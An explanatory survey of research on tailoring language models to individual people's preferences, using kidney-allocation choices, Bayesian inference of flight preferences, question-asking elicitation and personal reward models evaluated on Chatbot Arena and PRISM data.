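# Aligning language models to individual decision-makers' preferences

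## What it means to align a model with one person's decisions

Aligning a language model to an individual decision-maker means getting the model to choose, recommend or act as that particular person would. Developers usually tune models toward what people in general like, which works well enough when people agree. Individual alignment is for cases where reasonable people want different things and no single answer is right for all of them. The target is the description of the decision-maker's preferences that the model has to match, and it can consist of text, past choices or numbers.

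In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked members of the public over two weeks which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. A transplant would give Patient A 10 more years of life and Patient B 20. Patient A has waited five years, has one elderly dependent, is underweight and could work 20 hours a week afterwards. Patient B has waited three years, has no dependents, is obese and could work 40 hours. Among the 52 people whose answers were analysed, 52.9% of responses favoured A and 47.1% favoured B. A person can favour A for the longer wait and the dependent, or B for the extra 10 years of life, without getting any facts wrong.

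### Why one model for everyone fails here

The standard way to tune a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual mathematics assumes all the raters share one preference mechanism.

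*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when raters disagree, a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores ranks answers by their Borda score, an 18th-century voting measure that here equals the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. With two answers, that amounts to majority rule. The 53–47 split on the kidney becomes a small gap in score, about 0.12 in favour of A. Training can then magnify the gap, because it multiplies the model's original odds of recommending A over B by exp(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend either patient and β is 20, it ends up recommending A 91% of the time, even to someone who would give the kidney to B.

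A different problem arises when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose half the raters rank "give it to A" first and "give it to B" last, and the other half do the reverse. All of them rank a careful "it depends" second and a sloppy "it depends" third. Compared with a randomly chosen alternative, the careful "it depends" wins two-thirds of the time, while each firm answer wins only half the time. The reward model therefore scores the careful "it depends" highest, even though no rater ranked it first.

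### Preferences, utility and the logit choice rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person ranks one option above another. Suppose that someone can compare any two options, and that whenever they rank X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, they rank X at least as high as Z. Then, for any finite set of options, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that one option has a higher utility than another exactly when the person prefers it.

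A stated preference is what a person says they value or would choose. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they value. The kidney answers are stated preferences, since no real patient's treatment depended on them. Revealed preferences are often more trustworthy, but choices need interpreting too. The encyclopedia gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Anyone who saw only the guest decline the apple would conclude that the guest would rather have nothing than an apple.

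Economists have argued over how to define preferences since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices, without reference to mental states. Critics reply that preferences are mental states, and that choices also depend on beliefs. Their objection matters in practice for alignment, because a model that copies a person's choices without the reasons behind them will keep copying those choices where the reasons no longer apply.

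People are also not perfectly consistent, so a model of a person needs some room for chance. The logit choice rule provides it:

P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

P(i) is the probability that the person chooses option i, u_i is the utility of that option, and the sum runs over all the options. In *The Conditional Logit Model*, Rodríguez derives the rule by adding a random error to each utility and assuming the person chooses the option with the highest total. The errors must follow a type I extreme value distribution. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the utilities. The person chooses the option with the higher utility with probability 73% if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. If the gap is 0, each option has a probability of 50%.

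Two invented decision-makers, Miriam and Tom, face the same kidney choice. They consider three of the features and weight them differently. Each person's utility gap is the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

| | Patient A minus Patient B | Miriam's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | −10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Years waited | +2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
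| Dependents | +1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Utility gap** | | **+1.0** | **−1.0** |
| **Chance of choosing A** | | **73%** | **27%** |

Averaging the two people's weights reduces the gap between the two options to zero, so the pooled model chooses at random, which describes neither person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated weights of this kind for each participant by finding the values that best fitted that person's answers.

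A known weakness of the rule is its implication that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. In Rodríguez's example, half of commuters take the train, and the rest split evenly between red buses and blue ones. If the blue buses stop running, their passengers will presumably switch to the red ones, leaving the train's share at half, but the rule predicts that it will rise to two-thirds. The same problem arises with language models because they readily produce many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies can distort the scores that a reward model learns.

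### Four ways to give a model a target

The simplest way to align a model with one person's decisions is to describe the person in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The description might be "Tom cares more about years of life than about time on the waiting list." Tom can read this and correct it. But words are vague about amounts, and "cares more" doesn't settle whether ten years of life outweigh eight years of waiting.

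Another way is to show the model Tom's past choices and have it infer the pattern. Those choices reflect trade-offs that Tom might struggle to put into words, but a handful of choices will fit many different explanations. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences explicit when the person states them and implicit when a system has to infer them from indirect signals such as behaviour. Explicit preferences tend to be informative but scarce, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, so systems often rely on records of the user's past behaviour.

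Developers can also train the model on the person's data, adjusting its parameters (or a small added set of them) until its output fits that person's choices. This takes far more data per person, and nobody can read the preferences the model has learned. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on each participant's own choices about who should receive a kidney. They compared these with GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on everyone's pooled choices. The personal networks made fewer errors for every type of participant, but the personal and pooled models also differed in architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the personal data.

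The fourth way is to shift the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Researchers record the activations on text that shows a lot of some attribute and on text that shows little of it, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model is answering. An attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone decides, such as risk aversion or giving weight to a patient's moral merit. The size of the multiple controls how strongly the model shows the attribute, but too large a multiple garbles the output. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as an online service rarely give.

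Whichever route supplies the target, the model that has one is the aligned model, and the same model without one is the baseline model.

### What a test has to include

An alignment score measures how closely a model's choices match a person's choices or target. Each study defines its own score, and the number means almost nothing without points of comparison. Suppose Tom makes 100 new choices between pairs of kidney patients and the aligned model predicts 78 of them. Coin tosses would get about 50, the chance baseline, but comparing 78 with 50 overstates how well the model captures Tom's own preferences, because nearly everybody agrees on some of the choices. A model with no information about Tom that simply gives other people's most common answer gets 70. When Tom answers the same 100 questions two weeks later, he repeats 85 of his original answers. This is the retest ceiling, the practical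 upper limit on predicting his choices. Information about Tom therefore added 8 of the 15 points available between 70 and 85, a little over half.

Real data suggest that there can be little room for a model tailored to one person to improve on a generic one. Boerstler and colleagues included three choices about who should receive a kidney that they expected to be uncontroversial, and more than 99% of responses agreed on each. A model with no information about the individual would score very well on a test made up of such questions. They also fitted a statistical model to each participant and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. On average, models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, while models of the same person fitted to separate sessions agreed on 80%. The true difference is probably bigger than seven points, because each same-person model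 was fitted to only one session, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of them. Even for a hypothetical participant who always followed a fixed rule, models fitted to separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

The retest ceiling isn't a strict limit, either. If someone gives their usual answer 90% of the time, two of their answers will match only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. So it matters which figure a study reports. Boerstler and colleagues report how often people gave their own most common answer, which was 86% for the choice between Patients A and B. A person with exactly that rate would match a randomly chosen earlier answer about 76% of the time.

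Finally, a test needs criterion validity, which is evidence that its score predicts the outcome people care about. A proxy test is one that is easy to run and stands in for that outcome. For example, matching Tom's survey answers is a proxy for matching the decisions he would make on a transplant committee with real files. Testing whether the proxy is good requires collecting both kinds of decision and checking whether high scores on one go with high scores on the other. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the laypeople's hypothetical choices in their study may differ from the decisions of medical professionals.

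### When the target moves

So far we have assumed that Tom already has preferences and that we only need to measure them. Psychologists have had doubts about this assumption for over half a century. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

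If choices and prices both express one set of utilities, students should put a higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed. Reversals persisted among 14 other students who played for real money, even though they were reminded of their earlier answers and could change them. These students priced the long shot higher 56% of the time after choosing the safe bet, and priced the safe bet higher 11% of the time after choosing the long shot.

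Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, while people who choose between bets have no such starting point. This is a problem for alignment because a model trained on a student's choices and a model trained on the same student's prices would recommend different bets, though both could be said to follow the student's preferences. A retest wouldn't reveal the conflict if it used the same kind of question both times.

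People's moral choices can change even when the question stays the same. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who compared kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons twice, in shuffled order. People departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. This instability made one type of personal model less accurate. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted weights both varied a lot than for the steadiest participants. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also increased as participants made more choices after the model was trained.

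How a model should handle changes in a person's decisions depends on why they change. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. A model should ignore the effects of tiredness but follow the clearer preferences, and it can't distinguish the two from choices alone. Asking people to explain themselves may help, though it can also change their preferences again. Some of the people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count once they had to give reasons.

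*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check that a person has stable preferences before personalising anything to them. The person's answers should hold up over time and across rewordings, fit with their related attitudes, and predict what they do. The paper allows for some inconsistency, since someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four may have a real but weak preference. The logit rule represents this as a utility gap of about 1.1, but it can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

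### Predicting, advising and acting

A model can use the same target to do three jobs. It can predict what a person would choose. A digital twin does this by using a language model and rich data about one real person to answer as that person. A model can also advise someone who then makes the decision. Or it can act for them through delegation, which means letting a system decide or act without checking each decision.

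How a model should use Miriam's 73% probability of choosing A depends on its job. To get the best score for predicting her single choices, it should say A every time. To simulate how she behaves over many such cases, it should say A in 73% of them. These answers are less useful for advising her, because telling Miriam what she was already going to do doesn't help her. She may gain more from hearing that she is about to depart from her usual weights or has overlooked something, and that advice should be judged by whether she decides better by her own standards.

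An agent that acts for Miriam has to decide how to interpret the other 27%. If she makes those choices when tired, she would be unlikely to want the agent to reproduce them. If they reflect real doubt, the agent should probably stop and ask her. Its mistakes can also compound, because in the framework Xu and colleagues use, each action changes the situation for the next one. A prediction score on separate survey questions doesn't measure any of this. Before delegating, Miriam would also need to know how often the agent recognises a choice it should hand back to her.

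## Choosing flights: inferring preferences from a few choices

An assistant that books flights can learn what someone wants by watching which flights they pick. A few choices fit many explanations, so the assistant has to keep several possibilities open and update its confidence in each as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), later published in *Nature Communications*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested whether language models come close to Bayes' rule without special training, and whether training can bring them closer.

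### How one choice changes a belief

Suppose Tom is choosing between two flights. Flight A costs $100 and takes 8 hours, and Flight B costs $200 and takes 4. The assistant assumes Tom is either price-minded or time-minded. If he is price-minded, he loses 2 units of utility for every $100 and doesn't care about time, so A is worth −2 to him and B −4. If he is time-minded, he loses 0.5 units for every hour and doesn't care about price, so A is worth −4 and B −2. Under the logit rule, a price-minded Tom chooses A with probability 0.88 and a time-minded Tom chooses it with probability 0.12.

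Write θ for Tom's preferences. The probability that he has preferences θ and also chooses A is P(A | θ) P(θ). It is also P(θ | A) P(A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(θ | A) = P(A | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(A | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the assistant's belief before the choice. P(A | θ) is the likelihood, and P(θ | A) is the posterior, the assistant's belief after the choice. If the prior is even and Tom chooses A once, the probability that he is price-minded is (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88. That posterior becomes the prior for his next choice. If he chooses A again, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. If he chooses B instead, both explanations have a likelihood of 0.88 × 0.12, and the probability returns to 0.5.

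The assistant should average its predictions over the preferences Tom might have, weighted by how likely each one is. After he chooses A once, the chance that he picks A again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. An assistant that assumed he was price-minded would overconfidently predict 0.88.

The assistant's conclusion also depends on which possibilities it considers. Suppose we add a third possibility, that Tom cares about both price and time, with the same weights as before. Both flights would then be worth −6 to him, so he would pick each half the time. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the third has a probability of 54% after Tom picks A once and B once. An assistant that considered only the first two could never reach this conclusion, however many choices it saw.

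### The flight task

Qiu and colleagues built 624 simulated users. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. Each user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user with −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the researchers dropped the user who is indifferent to everything. Unlike Tom, these users always pick the flight with the highest weighted total.

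In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which one the user picked. After every round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

For comparison, they wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 users equal probability. Because the users never err, the likelihood is 1 if a set of weights would have produced the observed choice and 0 if it wouldn't, so each choice rules out the weights that don't fit. The program recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining weights. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The researchers treat this accuracy as an upper bound.

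The untrained language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Between those rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, went from 45% to 58%. The 720 people recruited to play the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a poor guess because as many simulated users prefer expensive flights as prefer cheap ones.

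Qiu and colleagues tried several ways of helping Gemma without training it. They asked it to reason step by step, gave it the flights as plain numbers and extended the interaction to 30 rounds, but its recommendations barely improved. When they gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it still scored only 38%. So the model was failing to turn preferences into a choice as well as failing to infer them. *BayesBench* (2026) describes a similar gap with film ratings, where models could identify the type of user but didn't reliably predict that user's next rating.

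All these flight results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, most of them small. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much their training would help newer models that reason at length before answering.

### Training on guesses instead of answers

The researchers then trained three of the small models on 6,240 dialogues, ten for each simulated user. In one version, oracle teaching, the assistant in the dialogues always recommends the flight the user goes on to pick. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations and is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives each model's accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

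| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's wrong guesses than from right answers because, early in a dialogue, the right answer depends on preferences the model cannot yet know. The same three flights have different right answers for different users, and much of that variation is noise to the model. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on what has already happened in the dialogue, so a model can learn the rule that produces it.

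Random mistakes don't provide the same benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The teacher's prior also matters, but less. Gemma reached 66% even when it learned from a Bayesian Assistant whose starting assumptions were the opposite of Gemma's.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle-taught model 69%. They used linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, to recover each model's internal estimate of the user's preferences. Putting these estimates into the utility formula raised agreement to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model and 78% for the oracle-taught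 model, so the oracle-taught model had learned things about the user that it wasn't using.

They also overwrote part of each model's internal state with a different estimate of the user and checked whether its recommendations changed when they should. On a measure where chance is about 50%, the Bayesian-taught model scored 77% and the oracle-taught model 52%. This is decent evidence that Bayesian teaching gave the model a working but imperfect estimate of the user.

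The training also carried over to other kinds of choice. Without seeing any hotels in training, Bayesian-taught Gemma recommended the right hotel 66% of the time after five rounds, compared with 53% after oracle teaching and 37% with no training. On a web shopping task with descriptions of real products, the scores were 73%, 61% and 54%. Training directly on shopping data gave 84%. For Qwen, the shopping scores for the two kinds of teaching were not significantly different. The transfer to shopping is more impressive because a shopper's possible preferences are hard to list in full, so there is no exact Bayesian program to copy.

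### Asking instead of watching

Learning from a user's choices can be slow, because the flights on offer may reveal little about their preferences. An alternative is to ask the user directly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative elicitation, in which a language model writes its own questions for the user. The study recruited 388 people for tasks in three areas: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In the generative versions, GPT-4 spent up to five minutes asking a participant open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing examples for the participant to judge. It then predicted the participant's answers to new cases.

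Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. GPT-4 predicted people better from yes-or-no questions than from these paragraphs in all three areas, although the bread result wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because people are bad at writing down their own rules. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Replacing the participants with simulated people worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but failed for the moral questions.

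GPT-4 chose those questions because a prompt told it to be informative, without calculating anything. The calculation uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The expected information gain of a question q with possible answers y is:

EIG(q) = H[P(y)] − Σ_θ P(θ) H[P(y | θ)]

The first term is how uncertain the answer is now. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if the assistant knew the person's preferences. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those preferences.

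With an even prior over the two possible Toms, asking Tom to choose between A and B gives 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits of information about which one he is. A choice between a $100, 4-hour flight and a $200, 8-hour flight gives none, because either Tom would take the cheaper, faster one 88% of the time. Two identical flights also give none, because either Tom would pick each one half the time. A starker trade-off, between a $100, 12-hour flight and a $300, 4-hour flight, gives 0.87 bits.

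Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask questions this way. A Bayesian program picked the questions with the highest expected gain, and the model learned to imitate the program's questions and its running estimate of the user's preferences. In the film task, a simulated user with hidden weights on eight attributes answers ten questions of the form "do you prefer this film to that one?" The model then recommends one of 40 unseen films. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite and random picks average about 0.5, the model's recommendations improved from 0.50 to 0.10, which is roughly the fourth or fifth best of the 40 films. The Bayesian program scored 0.07.

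Models trained only on the questions and final recommendations gathered plenty of information but often failed to use it. Writing out the estimate of the user before each step fixed much of that. This fits with Gemma's trouble in the flight task. The skill transferred little to a task that the researchers left out of training, whereas the flight training carried over to hotels and shopping. The researchers' tasks were more varied and included recommending films, guessing words and working out hidden circuits, while hotels and shopping still involve picking one of several options for a person.

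Information can also be worthless if it wouldn't change what the assistant does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore score a question by how much it should improve the final decision, minus the cost of bothering the user:

Net value(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

Here b is the assistant's current belief, b_y is its belief after hearing answer y, V is the expected utility of the best available action under that belief, and c is the penalty for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

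Suppose the assistant has to book A or B for Tom and can first ask which type he is, knowing he will answer truthfully. With an even prior, either booking has an expected value of −3, and knowing his type would raise that to −2, so asking gains 1 unit. Asking gains 0.24 units after he has chosen A once, and only 0.04 after he has chosen A twice. If Tom's annoyance at each question subtracts 0.1 units, the assistant should still ask after one choice but not after two.

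Dong and colleagues tested the rule on an eight-feature version of the flight task, and on guessing games, medical diagnosis and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities in the formula came from the language model itself and weren't always accurate. In a mixed game of guessing animals and diseases, with the highest penalty per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 using the rule, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than never asking.

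Questions also burden some people more than others. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat how often someone wants to confirm things as another preference for an agent to infer, though they too tested this on simulated users.

### What happens with real choosers

Simulated users are convenient, but their preferences are easier to infer than real people's. Qiu and colleagues' simulated users choose flights by a weighted sum of four features, and the Bayesian Assistant is built on exactly this rule. A high score shows that an assistant can recover the weights when they exist, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

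To check, the researchers recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their preferences for the four features on a scale from 1 to 5, then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. Although the researchers told them to stick to their stated preferences, people picked the flight their ratings implied only 60% of the time.

Some of that is surely inattention, but the formula may also be wrong. A weighted sum can represent someone who wants to leave as early or as late as possible, but not someone who wants to leave at ten in the morning and dislikes both six o'clock and midnight. Such a person would look inconsistent however carefully they chose. The study didn't ask people to make the same choice twice, so it has no measure of their consistency that could separate the two explanations.

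Every trained model and the Bayesian Assistant did worse with real people than with simulated ones. The Bayesian-taught models still improved from round to round and beat the oracle-taught ones. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, which they had learned from.

The Assistant uses an all-or-nothing likelihood, so if a person slips once, their true weights get a probability of zero, and no later choice can raise that probability above zero. In the example with two Toms, choosing A and then B would rule out both and leave the Assistant dividing zero by zero. The logit rule avoids this by allowing for mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues made simulated users choose a wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, Bayesian-taught Gemma again held up better than the Assistant.

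The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people, even without learning anything over the rounds. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so assuming that everyone did was a good guess. When the researchers restricted the simulated users to preferences that participants had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of learning about the individual came from simulating a population in which every preference was equally common.

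*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gives a broader test, using seven datasets of real people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. It uses Bayes' rule with the logit likelihood, and gets the prior by asking a language model what a person would probably pay for things like an hour saved. Before any of a person's choices were observed, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformative one. On most of the datasets, giving the language model details such as the person's age and income added little, so the useful information it provided was mainly about people in general.

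They also compared explicit updating with putting a person's past choices in the prompt and asking the model to predict the next one. Prompting was never significantly better, and on some datasets it fell up to 17 points behind as choices accumulated. The model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might close the gap. For now, the result favours using a language model for the starting guess and updating it with a few lines of arithmetic.

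Six of the seven datasets record what people said they would choose in a survey. The seventh records trips that Londoners actually made on foot or by bicycle, public transport or car. On that dataset, a statistical model fitted to other travellers' trips predicted 71% of a new traveller's choices with no information about them. Adding facts such as age and car ownership raised this to 78%. An assistant that learns from someone's own trips has to beat those figures, not just chance, to show that it has learned much about that person.

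## Chat answers: learning what each user prefers from ratings

A system that learns someone's taste in chat answers also has to work out which features matter, because answers don't come with an obvious list of features, as flights do with price and duration. It usually learns from votes between pairs of answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site's leaderboard pools everybody's votes.

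Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, asked how well a ranking based on pooled votes represents any one voter's preferences. They took a public Chatbot Arena dataset with 13,383 users, kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times, and ranked 20 models separately for each.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry

They built the rankings in two ways. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts every model at 1,000 points and updates the ratings after each vote. If models a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of a is:

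E_a = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

After the vote, R_a changes by K × (S − E_a), where S is 1 if a wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. K is 32 here, so a win over an equally rated model adds 16 points. A 400-point lead gives a model 10-to-1 odds of winning.

The Bradley-Terry method gives each model a strength β. The probability that the user prefers a to b is:

P(a beats b) = β_a / (β_a + β_b)

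This is the logit rule for two options, with β = exp(u). Fitting it means finding the strengths that maximize the joint probability of all of a user's votes. Unlike Elo ratings, these strengths don't depend on the order of the votes. Chatbot Arena's developers switched to Bradley-Terry for that reason, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026).

Gârbacea and colleagues compared each personal ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

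| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users, and suggest that Bradley-Terry is better at picking up individual taste.

### How much of the divergence is noise

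The second conclusion is hard to accept. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the methods, not the users. A ranking that was pure noise would also have a correlation near zero.

Estimates of each user's preferences could be quite noisy because they rest on few votes. The 115 users entered 59 different prompts on average, and the least active entered 25. At one vote per prompt, each of the 20 models appears in about six votes from an average user and two or three from the least active user.

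Bradley-Terry works poorly with so little data. Suppose model X wins its only vote, while model Y wins nine out of ten. The strength that best fits X's perfect record is infinite, so X ranks above Y. Elo more sensibly ranks Y first, giving it about 1,100 points and X 1,016 if their opponents all have 1,000. Software can limit the problem by pulling extreme strengths toward the average, but a ranking from a handful of votes will still be unreliable.

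Even the Elo figure may owe a lot to noise. Suppose all 115 users share exactly the same taste. The correlation to expect between a personal ranking and the overall one is then roughly:

s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true strengths, and e is the typical error in estimating one strength from one user's votes. If s is 100 Elo points, e is about 145 points for a user with 59 votes and 225 points for a user with 25 votes. The expected correlations are 0.56 and 0.41, so users with identical preferences could produce a correlation close to the observed 0.43. If the models differ more in strength than this, such users would agree more closely, and more of the observed divergence would reflect real differences in preference.

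Two checks would settle much of this. The first simulates users who share one taste and cast as many votes as the real users. The second splits each real user's votes in half and compares the rankings from the two halves. Gârbacea and colleagues' main analysis includes neither. Their confidence intervals show how precisely they estimated the average correlation, not whether any one user's ranking is reliable.

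They do offer some evidence of real differences. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than guessing the average, and Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the model's design by its performance on those same 18. Topics also make the result harder to interpret, because someone who mostly asks for code and someone who mostly asks for stories could rank models differently even if they would agree on every answer.

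### How a personal reward model works

A personal reward model scores individual answers instead of ranking whole models. The score that user u gives to answer y to prompt x is:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

Here f is a list of features that a neural network computes in the same way for everyone, and w_u is the user's own short list of weights. The model of Miriam and Tom's kidney choices had the same form, except that now the network has to learn the features too. As before, the logit rule turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

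Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second on detail and 1 point lower on warmth. If Tom's weights are 1 and 0.5, the weighted gap is 1.5 and he prefers the first answer with probability 82%. If Miriam's are −0.5 and 1, the gap is −2 and she prefers the first answer with probability 12%. Training adjusts the features and every user's weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

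Sharing features across users makes a few comparisons from each person useful. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward model that describes each answer with 4,096 numbers. Thirty comparisons are too few to estimate 4,096 separate weights for Tom, but if developers have already used other people's data to reduce those numbers to eight features, he needs only eight weights. To add a new user, developers freeze the features and fit only that person's weights with ordinary logistic regression.

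The features have to come from data that record who made each choice. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary pooled reward model worked no better than not personalising at all, probably because tracking a property such as length doesn't improve a pooled model's predictions when half the raters like long answers and half dislike them.

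They also proved a bound on prediction error. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed budget, the bound is lower with many raters making a few comparisons each than with a few raters making many.

The formula may not fit real users well. Guan and colleagues point out that someone may want professional answers to technical questions and empathetic ones in casual conversation. A fixed set of weights can represent this only if the features account for context.

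### Results on real users

The usual test is PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. The participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave.

Bose and colleagues reported that their personal reward model predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single shared model, with fewer than four training examples per user. It did just as well on new users.

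That result hasn't held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code formatted the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model. They report that private correspondence with the original authors supports this explanation.

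They then split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal part contributes. The test used 200 users of Community Alignment, a larger dataset of the same kind, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. Accuracy was about 67% with or without the personal part, and 64% for the off-the-shelf reward model. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted from 5 to 50 comparisons each never beat the shared weights. On PRISM, the weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than the weights fitted to someone else.

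The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The null result is therefore evidence against strong personal preferences, but it doesn't rule out weaker ones or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

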